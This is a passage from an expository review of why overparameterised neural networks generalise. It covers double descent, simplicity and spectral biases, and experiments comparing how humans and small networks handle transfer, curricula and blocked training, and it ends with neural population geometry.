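Wrong labels make the peak higher, and several common practices remove it. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that researchers no longer expect a peak when they use suitable regularisation, such as penalising large weights or stopping training early. The peak is also generally missing from studies of how language models improve with size. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) reports a peak only when the training method can reach a low enough error on the training set, which takes many steps near the threshold.

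Test error may also have more than one peak, and *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, 2020) describes two. One occurs where the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions, and comes purely from noise in the labels. The other occurs where the number of examples equals the number of parameters. It comes partly from the network's random starting weights, so it remains when every label is correct, but regularisation can suppress it.

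Averaging over many solutions has a similar effect. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image classifiers of increasing width on labels drawn at random from ten classes. The best possible prediction for such labels gives each class a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10). Near the peak, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they gave high probabilities to wrong classes. When they instead used a noisy form of gradient descent to sample many sets of weights that suited the data, and averaged the predictions, the loss was 2.303. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on a single solution when many are available, although Cheng and Spiegel consider the cause in deep networks only partly understood.

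The second descent doesn't always end in good generalisation. Diffusion models, which generate images, learn to remove noise added to pictures during training. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 small photographs of faces. Error on new faces peaked and fell again as the models grew, but it levelled off above its first minimum, and the largest models reproduced their training pictures. The best way to remove noise from the training pictures alone is to steer every noisy image back to one of them, and training approached this solution. When Urfin and colleagues stopped training early, large models did better than unregularised models of any size.

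Excess parameters thus increase the number of possible solutions, and the result depends on which one training reaches. There are three proposed explanations for why training so often reaches a good one.

### Simple functions fill more of parameter space

The first account concerns a network before any training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function the network computed. Some functions turned up very often, whereas hardly any would have turned up twice if all were equally likely. All of these frequent functions were simple, meaning that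 a compression program could shorten their list of 128 outputs.

A theorem from algorithmic information theory limits how probable a complex function can be:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*).

Here *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights produce the function *f*, *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the length in bits of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given network. The theorem describes the form a bias would take, but Valle Pérez and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove that a network has any bias. Their evidence for the bias comes from the experiment.

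To show that this bias causes good generalisation, researchers had to change its strength. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025) found that in one type of network, larger random starting weights weaken the bias by making complex functions more common. They trained a strongly biased and a weakly biased version on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made a training error, then tested both on the other 64. The weakly biased version did much worse on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones.

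Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias was still too weak, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about 1,000 times as many functions of complexity 20 as of complexity 10. If each complex function is 1,000 times less probable, the two groups have equal total probability, and the training data can determine which group the learned function comes from. If the exponent in the bias is half as large, each complex function is only 32 times less probable, so the complex group has 32 times the total probability of the simple one. The training data then eliminate many functions, since one that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of only 0.9⁶⁴, about one in 850, of fitting 64 random examples. By combining the starting bias with this elimination, Mingard and colleagues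 closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned.

The argument assumes that gradient descent reaches each function that fits the training data roughly as often as random weights would. Experiments support this informal assumption. In one that Wilson cites, researchers drew random weights until some fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. The evidence is less direct for ordinary image networks. Mingard and colleagues showed that larger starting weights again led to worse generalisation, but they could not calculate the full prediction for systems of that size. They also think that gradient descent probably adds useful biases of its own.

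What mathematicians have proved is that a simple rule that fits is a safe bet on new cases from the same source. If a rule has a description of *K* bits, fixed in a coding scheme chosen before seeing the data, then with 95% probability

true error ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, a rule of 1,000 bits has a true error at most 8 percentage points above its training error. For a rule of 100,000 bits the margin is 83 points, which is useless. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, and Wilson reports that larger trained networks often compress to smaller files than small ones do.

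### Strong patterns first

The second account is about the order in which gradient descent learns. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved the equations that describe learning in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Stacking such layers doesn't let a network compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it changes how the network learns.

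Consider a version of their example with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits this table of facts into independent distinctions, each with a strength *s*. From very small starting weights, a network with two layers of weights learns a distinction in a time of about

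*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small initial strength of the distinction in the network. With only one layer of weights, the time is τ ln(*s*/ε). The table gives the times for τ = 1 and ε = 0.001.

| What the network learns | Strength | Time, two layers | Time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
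| Canary versus salmon, and oak versus rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The deeper network learns broad distinctions well before fine ones, as children tend to do. It also makes a temporary mistake. Once it has learned the first two rows, its output for "salmon can fly" is 0.5, because one of the two animals can fly. The output returns to 0 only when the network separates the two animals. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake with children's belief that worms have bones, a belief nobody taught them.

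This order helps generalisation because patterns shared by many items are strong and accidents of a single example are usually weak, so training can stop before the network learns the accidents. Some patterns are too weak to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues calculate that, in a noisy collection of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a network can pick out a category of 40 items that share 40 features if the signal is about as strong as the noise, but it misses a somewhat smaller category. These results are theorems about linear networks that start from small weights and learn slowly. The likeness to children is qualitative, since nobody fitted the equations to a child's learning curve.

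### Smooth functions before jagged ones

The third account also concerns order, but the order depends on how fast the correct answer changes as the input changes. Extremely wide networks with suitable starting weights behave almost like linear models during training. Their error is a sum of waves, and the wave with index *k* shrinks in proportion to exp(−λₖ*t*), where *t* is training time. For common designs, λₖ is larger for slow waves than for rapid ones. If λ is 1 for a slow wave and 0.01 for a rapid one, then at time 5 less than 1% of the slow error remains, but 95% of the rapid error does. If training stops then, the network has learned the smooth trend but little of the rapid variation.

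Nasim Rahaman and colleagues tested this in 2019, in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, by training ordinary networks on sums of sine waves. The networks learned the slow waves first, even when the rapid ones were larger. If strength alone set the order, they would have learned the larger waves first, so how a network receives its inputs also matters. In Saxe and colleagues' example, by contrast, the four items are unrelated labels, with none lying between two others. Mingard and colleagues add that theories of this kind show how a network's bias must match its task, but don't explain why it so often does.

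### Simplicity in human learning

Psychologists proposed a simplicity bias for people well before double descent became famous. Nick Chater, co-author of the program-length version of Shepard's law, argued in the 1990s that the mind chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of what it has observed. Jacob Feldman tested a similar idea in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000). He taught people concepts defined by a few yes-or-no features. He wrote each concept as the shortest possible formula using only "and", "or" and "not", and scored it by how many times the formula mentions a feature. "Red" scores 1. "Red or square, but not both" scores 4, because its shortest formula is "(red and not square) or (square and not red)". "An odd number of the features red, square and large" scores 10. People learned higher-scoring concepts less well.

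Formula length was not the only influence on difficulty. Swapping a concept's members and non-members leaves the formula length unchanged, but people found the version with fewer members easier. The findings concern how hard concepts are to learn, so they are only indirect evidence about how people extend a concept to new cases.

A learner with room for many complex rules can still settle on a simple one. Chater's view is therefore compatible with Marina Dubova and Sabina Sloman's proposal that people, like large networks, may gain from more representational capacity than a task demands. This is still a conjecture about people, and extra capacity doesn't help some networks. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a network to predict the next step of several moving systems. Without a narrow layer that forced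 it to compress its input, the network fitted the training systems but failed on new ones. Adding units to that layer helped, however, until it had as many units as the input had dimensions.

### Simple in which language?

People and networks could both favour simplicity and still generalise differently, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. For example, a lamp with two switches, A and B, might be dark when both are off and lit when only one is on. This leaves open whether it is lit when both are on. The two obvious rules are that the lamp is lit when at least one switch is on, and that it is lit when exactly one is on. The table shows how many words (switches and connectives) each rule takes in two languages. One has "and", "or" and "not", while the other has "exactly one of" in place of "or".

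| Rule | Prediction with both on | Words with "or" | Words with "exactly one of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one switch is on | Lit | 3 | 6 |
| Exactly one switch is on | Dark | 8 | 3 |

Either language can express both rules. If two learners use different languages and each chooses the shortest rule that fits, their rules will match on every case they have seen but give different answers for the new one.

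The standard reply is a theorem that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of a thing differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. This constant hardly matters for large bodies of data, but it can matter a great deal for a single choice between rules, because a difference of 20 bits makes a rule about a million times less probable to one learner than to another. Enough relevant evidence will overcome this difference, but if nobody ever turns on both switches at once during training, a million further observations of the other three positions won't reduce it. The choice of language therefore matters most out of distribution, where the proved guarantees don't apply.

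Research on networks faces the same difficulty. Mingard and colleagues measure a function's simplicity by listing its outputs in a fixed order of inputs and compressing the list. A function whose list is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones is very simple by this measure, but the same function would look complex if they shuffled the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula, also correlate with a function's probability. But the measures disagree about some functions, and it is still unclear which one best captures regularity in the real world.

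A network can also learn a simple rule that is not the one its users want. A rule that separates cows from camels by the colour of the ground may do well on every test photograph from the same collection but fail on a cow at the beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting a simple solution to a problem that has long resisted one, because it is likely to depend on superficial features like ground colour.

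Experiments can reveal something about a learner's language. The odd-number rule takes a very short computer program, but it is as jagged as a function can be, since changing any one feature reverses the answer. If people had "exactly one of" as a basic operation, they could state that rule by mentioning features only three times, whereas "at least two of the three" takes at least four mentions. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins found in 1961 that people learn the odd-number rule more slowly than the "at least two" rule. On this concept, people behave more like a network biased towards smooth functions than like a programmer looking for the shortest code.

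## People and networks given the same task

The result on the odd-number rule compares people's learning with a theory about networks. Researchers can test the similarity more directly by giving people and networks the same training and then the same new cases. Three recent experiments did this with small networks that started from random weights and learned only the task. A language model may resemble people because it was trained on an enormous amount of text that people wrote. These small networks saw no such text, so if they behave like people, the reason must be the task, the way both learn, or settings the researchers chose.

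The tasks are tiny compared with what people learn outside a laboratory. The networks are tiny too, and the smallest has about 160 adjustable numbers. All three experiments come from Christopher Summerfield's group at the University of Oxford, and nearly all the participants were online volunteers aged 18 to 40, so we can't treat the experiments as independent checks on one another.

### When one task helps or harms another

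Someone who has learned French will find Italian easier than someone who has learned Korean, but may then start using Italian words when speaking French. Psychologists use the term transfer when earlier learning helps with a new task, and interference when new learning harms performance on an old one. Networks trained by gradient descent on one task after another often lose the first one completely. Researchers call this catastrophic interference and have often contrasted it with people's ability to accumulate skills over a lifetime.

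Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, tested that contrast. Their 305 participants learned where six imaginary plants grow on a ring, in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter place was the same fixed angle from its summer place, for example 120° clockwise. Participants had to remember each summer place separately, but they could work out the winter places once they had learned the angle. For one of the six plants, they never got feedback on the winter place, so they could get it right only by generalising.

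After 120 trials, six new plants appeared, and people were not told that the task had changed. The angle stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for a second ("Near"), and shifted by 180° for a third ("Far"). After another 120 trials the first six plants came back, this time with feedback on summer only, and Holton and colleagues measured which of the two angles people used.

Each person had a matching network that received the same trials in the same order. The networks were linear with two layers of weights, the kind Saxe and colleagues had analysed. Each plant had its own input unit, and the output gave a place on the ring for each season. With only one layer, each plant would have had its own weights, so nothing learned about one plant could have helped with another.

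Similar tasks produced both more transfer and more interference. The Near networks quickly adapted the old angle to the new plants, but when the old plants came back, the networks applied the new angle to those too. The Far networks learned the second task more slowly and then returned to the first angle without any loss. People showed the same pattern more weakly. On a scale from 0 (always the first angle) to 1 (always the second), the Near group's average at the retest was about 0.2 higher than the Far group's.

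### Shared and separate subspaces

The cause of the networks' behaviour is visible in their 50-unit hidden layer. After training on the first task, the patterns of activity for the six plants lay in one plane of the 50-dimensional space of possible patterns. The new plants' patterns lay in the same plane in the Near condition and in a second plane, at 90° to the first, in the Far condition.

Some trigonometry shows why. The network represents a place on the ring by its cosine and sine, so each plant has four target numbers, two for each season. We can compare an old plant and a new plant with the same summer place by multiplying their matching targets and adding the results. The summer numbers contribute 1 and the winter numbers contribute cos *d*, where *d* is the shift between the two rules. The total, 1 + cos *d*, measures how much the two sets of targets overlap. For a shift of 30° it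 is 1.87 out of a possible 2. For a shift of 180° it is 0, even if the plants have different summer places.

In the Far condition, the existing plane is therefore no help with the new plants. Summer trials push a new plant's activity one way within the plane, and winter trials push it back. Learning plateaus until the network has built a new pair of directions from its tiny starting weights. In the Near condition, the existing plane works almost at once, and a small change to the connections leading out of it corrects the remaining 30°. But the old plants use the same connections, so their winter places move by 30° too.

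The networks differed from people in some ways. When the Far networks were first given the new plants, they applied the old angle in full, and their winter answers were almost opposite the correct places. People's errors in that condition were spread around the ring, and their accuracy fell much less. The networks also went through each person's sequence 100 times in each phase, because one pass was not enough to learn the task well.

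### Lumpers and splitters

The averages for people combine two different responses. Holton and colleagues left out the 14% of the Near and Far groups who never adopted the second angle. Of the remaining 80 people in the Near group, 47.5% used the second angle on the old plants, as the networks did. Holton and colleagues call these people "lumpers" and the rest, who went back to the first angle, "splitters". Charles Darwin used the same terms for two sorts of taxonomist.

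Networks can differ in a similar way, depending on the size of their starting weights. If these are very small, the network has to form its own hidden representations, which come to reflect the structure of the task. This is called rich learning. In lazy learning, the weights leading into the hidden layer start out large, so each plant already produces a distinct random pattern there, and the network mostly learns which answer goes with each pattern. The table compares the two kinds of network with the two groups of people. An accuracy of 1 is perfect, 0 means an answer on the opposite side of the ring, and random guessing averages 0.5.

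| | Splitters | Lazy networks | Lumpers | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy when the new plants appeared | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy on the winter place without feedback | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy on the summer places | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The rich networks had a loss of 0.17. A learner that knew the first angle perfectly and applied it to the new plants would have the same loss, because it would be off by 30° out of 180°. Lumpers did better than splitters wherever the angle helped, but were worse at remembering the individual summer places. They were also worse at recalling whether they had first seen a plant in the first or second half of the experiment (75.5% correct, against 90.2% for splitters). Differences in effort would not explain this mix of results, because a person who tries harder should do better on everything.

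The networks reproduce the direction of each difference in the table but not its size. On the winter place without feedback, for example, rich networks beat lazy ones by 0.35, while lumpers beat splitters by only 0.12. Holton and colleagues also tried three standard methods of preventing interference: replaying old examples, protecting the weights that mattered most for the first task, and giving each task its own module. None reproduced the splitters' whole profile, which includes poor generalisation, so lazy networks resemble splitters in more than their resistance to forgetting. However, nothing in the brain is known to correspond to the size of a network's starting weights, and nobody has tested whether a person who lumps plants together also lumps in other tasks.

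Giving each task its own module may matter less than expected. In *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) gave the plant task to recurrent networks, whose activity carries over from one step to the next. Some networks had one module for both tasks, and others had a separate module for each. With large starting weights, the two designs behaved much alike. With small starting weights, only the modular networks varied the overlap between tasks according to how similar the rules were, with the most overlap for identical rules and the least for opposite ones.

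### Inferring a rule or recalling an answer

Splitters seem to have relied on memory and lumpers on a rule. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) found that experimenters can push people towards either strategy by changing how often the examples repeat.

On each trial, participants saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven other pictures and seven digits, and had to press the correct digit. During training, the ring always contained a copy of the central picture, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the copy. Nobody told the participants this rule. They could discover it, or they could memorise which digit went with which picture. Using the rule is in-context learning, because the learner infers the answer from what is in view. Memorising the pairs is in-weights learning,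 because a network would have to store them by changing its connection weights during training.

Groups of 30 people each had 150 training trials, with the amount of repetition varying between groups. In the least repetitive training, every trial had a new central picture. In the most repetitive, one picture appeared 139 times, a second 9 times and a third twice. People were then tested without feedback. One test used new pictures, so only the rule could help. Another used familiar pictures but left the copy out of the ring, so only memory could help. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

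| Training | Correct on new pictures | Correct on familiar pictures with no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture different | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Nearly always the same picture | 17.0% | 97.4% |

The amount of repetition made no detectable difference to people's accuracy in training, which averaged about 86% by the end. Their training scores therefore did not predict how they would treat a new picture. When a familiar picture appeared in a ring that pointed to a different digit than in training, people who had seen varied pictures tended to follow the ring, while people who had seen repeated ones tended to answer from memory. A second sample of 120 people gave the same results.

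Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield then trained small transformers on a version of the task. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have a mechanism called attention that lets each item in a sequence draw information from the others. Transformers trained on varied examples scored nearly 100% on new items and about 10% on familiar items with no copy, and those trained on highly repetitive examples did the reverse. In both transformers and people, the switch from one strategy to the other came at about the same intermediate level of repetition, where the most common picture appeared 25 times in 150 trials.

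Two older network designs, one plain feed-forward and one recurrent, did not resemble people in this way. Like the transformers, they mastered the training examples, but they did not learn the rule under any of these conditions. However, other researchers have got both types to learn in context in other settings. The transformers needed far more practice than people, training on 640,000 examples (5,000 steps on batches of 128). Their "pictures" were short lists of random numbers.

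Very few people or transformers learned both strategies from any one of these sets of examples. But when half the trials came from the varied set and half from a repetitive one, in shuffled order, 34% of people and 62% of transformers did well on both tests.

To see how people applied the rule, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield blurred the display for another 40 participants, who could reveal only a small area at a time by moving the mouse. People who had trained on varied pictures usually uncovered the copy of the central picture and then the digit three steps on. A transformer trained in the same way also used two operations. Its first attention layer linked every picture in the ring to the digit three places ahead, and its second found the digit whose linked picture matched the central one. This similarity is not very surprising, because anyone who follows the rule has to find the copy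 and then the digit. People also worked in a different order from the transformer, looking for the copy first and then linking only that picture to its digit. The researchers warn against inferring that people and transformers share an algorithm.

People and transformers differed most clearly in how they responded to the curriculum, the order of the training examples. Two groups of 50 people had the same mixture of trials, but in blocks, with one group starting with the varied pictures and the other with the repeated ones. The group that started with the varied pictures did better on new pictures and remembered the familiar pictures equally well. Neither order led transformers to acquire both strategies. They learned the strategy that suited the first half of training, then lost it during the second.

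People's gain was modest. Two further groups, whose blocks alternated between varied and repeated pictures, did not differ significantly from the varied-first or the repeated-first group, so the experiment shows only that starting with varied pictures is better than starting with repeated ones. On a combined score for both strategies, the data barely favoured a difference between those two orders over no difference.

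### Rules first, exceptions later

Adult meerkats give their young dead prey to handle before live prey, and language teachers often present regular verbs before irregular ones. The benefit of such an order, called a curriculum, has been hard to reproduce in networks. For example, researchers in the BabyLM challenge train language models on fewer than 100 million words. Many of the first entrants tried a curriculum, and none had much success.

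Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, found a task where a curriculum helps both people and neural networks. They asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon insects into good and bad. The insects differed in wings, body pattern and antennae. One feature, such as the wings, was enough to sort six of them correctly, but the other two were exceptions. This rule with two exceptions is another of the concepts that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied in 1961.

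Everyone had 240 training trials in five blocks of 48, and 60 of those trials showed an exception. One group had the simple-to-complex order, in which the number of exceptions per block rose from 0 to 6, 12, 18 and 24. A second group had the reverse order, and a third had 12 exceptions in every block. Rubruck and colleagues then tested people on all eight insects without feedback and worked out which strategy best explained each person's answers. They did the same for 207 small networks, each trained on a single pass through one person's exact sequence of trials.

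| Order | People who used the rule and exceptions | Networks that did | People who used the rule alone | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Same mix throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

When the mix stayed the same throughout training, both people and networks started with a simplicity bias. They learned the one-feature rule first and applied it to every insect, so at first they did worse than chance on the exceptions.

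Some of this agreement comes from fitting the networks to people's results. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and random noise in the hidden layer, and adjusted how often a guess replaced the network's answer. They kept the settings, including guessing on 30% of trials, that best matched people's average learning curves under all three orders. The similarity of the curves is therefore weak evidence that networks learn as people do. The benefit of the curriculum is better supported, because the simple-to-complex order improved the networks' accuracy on exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations.

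Rubruck and colleagues think the curriculum helps learners undo an overly simple representation. While a network is learning the one-feature rule, its hidden activity comes to vary mostly along one direction, and the other two features nearly vanish from it. Gradient descent restores them slowly because weak activity produces only small weight changes. A growing number of exceptions pushes the network to separate the two exceptional insects. By the end of training, networks given the simple-to-complex order had slightly higher-dimensional hidden activity than networks given a constant mix (an effective dimensionality of 2.37 against 2.27), and networks with higher dimensionality tended to have learned the exceptions.

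If this is right, the curriculum should help most when a learner starts with a very simple representation. Rubruck and colleagues tested this with another 1,027 people, who first sorted a different set of insects. Half had to sort them by a single feature, and half by a combination of two. Everyone then learned the rule with exceptions. After one-feature training, the simple-to-complex order raised the share of people who used the full rule in the last block from 41.7% to 78.8%. After two-feature training, the share rose only from 51.4% to 73.4%. The order also helped the networks more after one-feature training, raising their accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 after two-feature training. This agreement is stronger evidence than the first, because the researchers refitted no settings except the rates of guessing.

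In a control experiment, Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer of some networks so that its representations could not change. The simple-to-complex order still improved accuracy on exceptions by about 11 points, whatever the earlier training had been. Simplified representations may well explain why earlier training changes the size of the benefit, but at least in these networks, the order also helped for some other reason.

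One possible explanation is recency, since learners given the simple-to-complex order had just finished a block in which half the insects were exceptions. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network an extra block with the standard mix before the test, the benefit of this order on exceptions shrank from 6.3 points to 4.0, and the harm from the complex-to-simple order disappeared. People did not get the extra block, so recency may explain part of their results too.

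After the simple-to-complex order, the networks were slightly less accurate on the six insects that follow the rule, whereas people were more accurate on those too.

### Why a curriculum helped one set of networks and not the other

The two experiments changed the order of training in different ways. Rubruck and colleagues introduced the exceptions gradually while ordinary insects still made up at least half of every block, so the networks kept practising the rule. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield replaced one kind of trial with the other halfway through, and their transformers lost what they had stopped practising. The complex-to-simple order in the insect task, which withdraws the exceptions, is closer to this second design, and the networks forgot there too.

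The two tasks also differ in whether relying on one strategy leads to errors. In the insect task, a network that has learned only the simple rule gets the exceptional insects wrong, and these errors push it towards the full solution. In the picture task, either strategy can give the right answer on a trial with a familiar picture, so training on these trials does little to preserve the other strategy in a transformer that relies on one.

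The amount of training may also matter. The insect networks had only 240 noisy trials and were still improving, so a better order could help them learn more in those trials. The transformers trained for thousands of steps, long enough for the second half of training to erase the effects of the first. Neither paper tests these explanations against each other. An experiment could do so by gradually introducing repeated pictures while the transformer still practised on varied ones.

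### One task at a time, or mixed?

An older experiment seemed to show a basic difference between people and networks. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, had about 200 people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. How well a tree grew depended on how leafy it was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other. Some people had 200 trials in one garden and then 200 in the other (blocked training). Others switched more often or had the two gardens in random order. The test used new trees and switched gardens at random.

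People who trained in the longest blocks did best, even on test trials where the garden had just changed, although they had practised only one such change. Those who trained in random order tended to use one rule for both gardens, judging trees by a mixture of leaves and branches. An image-recognition network, by contrast, learned both rules almost perfectly when trained in random order, but after blocked training its accuracy on the earlier garden fell to chance.

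Leafiness and branchiness are unrelated, so the gardens are more like the plant task's Far condition, in which people suffered little interference. This result therefore need not conflict with the Near condition, in which blocked training led almost half of the group to overwrite the first rule. The image network was not protected as Holton's Far networks were, probably because the two gardens shared the same trees. The same tree often required opposite answers, and only the background indicated which was correct, whereas in Holton's networks every plant had its own input.

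People also came to the experiment knowing a lot about trees. Flesch and colleagues asked another set of participants to arrange pictures of trees by similarity before training. Those who already sorted them by leaves and by branches benefited most from training in blocks. To give a network comparable knowledge, the researchers started it with what another network had learned from compressing and reconstructing pictures of trees. This reduced the forgetting but did not remove it. The original experiment was therefore partly comparing a learner who had years of visual experience with one that had none.

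Later models reproduce people's advantage from learning in blocks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* adds two features to a standard network. Signals for the garden in earlier trials carry over into the current one, which blurs the signal when the gardens alternate, and an additional learning rule ties particular hidden units to each garden. The model in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* scored 82.2% after blocked training and 79.3% after random order, compared with 91.8% and 87.6% for people. The first model was designed to match the human pattern, so its success is less informative than a match that arose without being designed in.

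Blocks don't always help people either. When Flesch and colleagues changed the task so that each garden's rule combined leaves and branches, people trained in long blocks no longer scored higher, although they still kept the two rules better separated. *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* used a single task that required combining two features. A blocked order harmed learning in both people and networks, while an order that became gradually harder improved it.

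Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, propose one explanation for both outcomes. If a learner can infer a task's rule from the examples at hand, it makes few errors, so its weights hardly change and earlier learning survives. It can therefore benefit from blocks, which put related examples side by side. If it can't find a rule, its errors cause large weight changes, and blocks do harm because learning each one overwrites what it learned from the previous one.

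Researchers tested a transformer on sorting items with two features into two categories. They first trained it on 12,000 different tasks in which one feature determined the category, until it could solve a new task of this kind from examples alone. On further tasks of this kind, it did better when the examples came in blocks than in random order. When the category depended on both features together, it did better with random order. People had shown the same pattern in an earlier study. Many psychologists explain such results with two separate learning systems, one for rules and one for gradual habit, but here a single network produced both effects.

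A second task tested compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Coloured animals appeared on a grid, where the colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other. In an earlier study, people saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out where the rest belonged. Of the 58 people who saw the examples in blocks, 47 succeeded, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw them in random order. The transformer also did better with blocks. When Russin and colleagues rotated the grid so that no simple rule applied, the transformer learned the examples better in random order, and they predict that people would too.

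The account also explains why people with less to hold in mind learn faster but remember less later, as earlier studies had found. Russin and colleagues imitated a heavier mental load by randomly blocking the transformer's attention to some of the examples. The transformer then made more errors and took longer to learn, but it recalled more when the examples were no longer in its input, because the errors had changed its weights.

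The transformer's preference for blocks came from its earlier training, in which all the examples had been in blocks. The experiment therefore shows that one network can have both preferences, but it does not explain why people have them. Two language models from 2022 and 2023, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, also did better on the coloured animals when the examples came in blocks, although nobody had trained them to do so. Russin and colleagues suspect this comes from how people organise their writing, in which case the models may have learned a human habit.

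The account fits less well with what happened to Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers. In the repetitive half of their training, the three-step rule still gave the right answer on every trial, so a transformer that had already learned it should have made few errors and changed little, but it lost the rule. One likely reason is that a network that answers correctly but without full confidence still has some error, which it can reduce over thousands of steps by memorising. Russin and colleagues used a learning rate 100 to 1,000 times smaller when they trained their transformers on new tasks, so the rules those networks had inferred may not have had time to fade.

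## What neural recordings show

Holton and colleagues traced their networks' errors to the angle between two planes of hidden activity. Neuroscientists can look for similar structure in brains by recording many neurons at once while an animal looks at pictures or runs through a maze. The shape of this activity predicts quite accurately how well a simple learner using the activity could handle new cases. It is much less clear that brains and networks arrive at the same shape.

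### From neurons to geometry

Suppose a monkey looks at pictures of hearts and circles while we record two of its neurons. If one neuron fires 9 times a second and the other 6 times, we can plot the response as the point (9, 6) on a graph with one axis per neuron. With 168 neurons the graph has 168 axes, but we calculate distances and angles in the same way. Researchers can build this space directly from the recordings, whereas they have to infer a psychological space from a learner's responses.

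A linear readout turns each point into a decision. It multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A single downstream neuron could do this by adjusting the strengths of its synapses. A simple way to set the weights is to subtract the average response to circles from the average response to hearts. If the average is (4, 10) for circles and (10, 4) for hearts, the weights are 6 and −6. The point halfway between the averages gives a total of 0, which serves as the threshold. The new response (9, 6) gives 18, which is above the threshold, so the readout classifies it as a heart.

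Some hearts will fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The number depends on the distance between the two clouds of points, and on how widely and in which directions they spread.

### Four quantities that determine the error

Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a formula for the average error of such a readout. In their model, each stimulus has several hidden variables, such as the size, position and angle of a shape. A task divides the stimuli into two classes according to a weighted sum of these variables, so "large or small" is one task and "left or right" is another. The readout learns a task from *p* labelled examples by a Hebbian rule, which sets each weight to the average of the neuron's activity times the label (+1 or −1). With equal numbers of examples in the two classes, this amounts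 to subtracting one average from the other, as above. Averaged over all possible tasks, the probability of error on a new stimulus is

*E* = (1/π) arctan √( π/(2*pc*²*D*) + 1/*f* + 1/*s* − 1 ).

The four quantities *c*, *D*, *f* and *s* come from three tables of covariances: Ψ between neurons, Ω between hidden variables, and Φ between neurons and hidden variables. N is the part of Ψ that the hidden variables don't explain, which counts as noise. Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, so Tr Ψ is the total variance of the neurons.

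| Quantity | Definition | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the hidden variables, *c* | Tr(ΦΦᵀ) / (Tr Ψ × Tr Ω) | Single neurons respond strongly to the hidden variables |
| Dimension, *D* | (Tr Ψ)² / Tr(Ψ²) | Activity varies in many directions |
| Separation of signals from one another, *f* | (Tr ΦΦᵀ)² / (Tr Ω × Tr(ΦᵀΦΩ⁻¹ΦᵀΦ)) | Independent variables change activity in uncorrelated directions, and by equal amounts |
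| Separation of signal from noise, *s* | (Tr ΦΦᵀ)² / (Tr Ω × Tr(ΦᵀNΦ)) | Noise lies in directions that the hidden variables don't use |

Dimension here, *D*, is a matter of degree. If activity varies equally in ten directions, *D* is 10. If it varies in two directions but 90% of the variance is in one of them, *D* is only 1.2.

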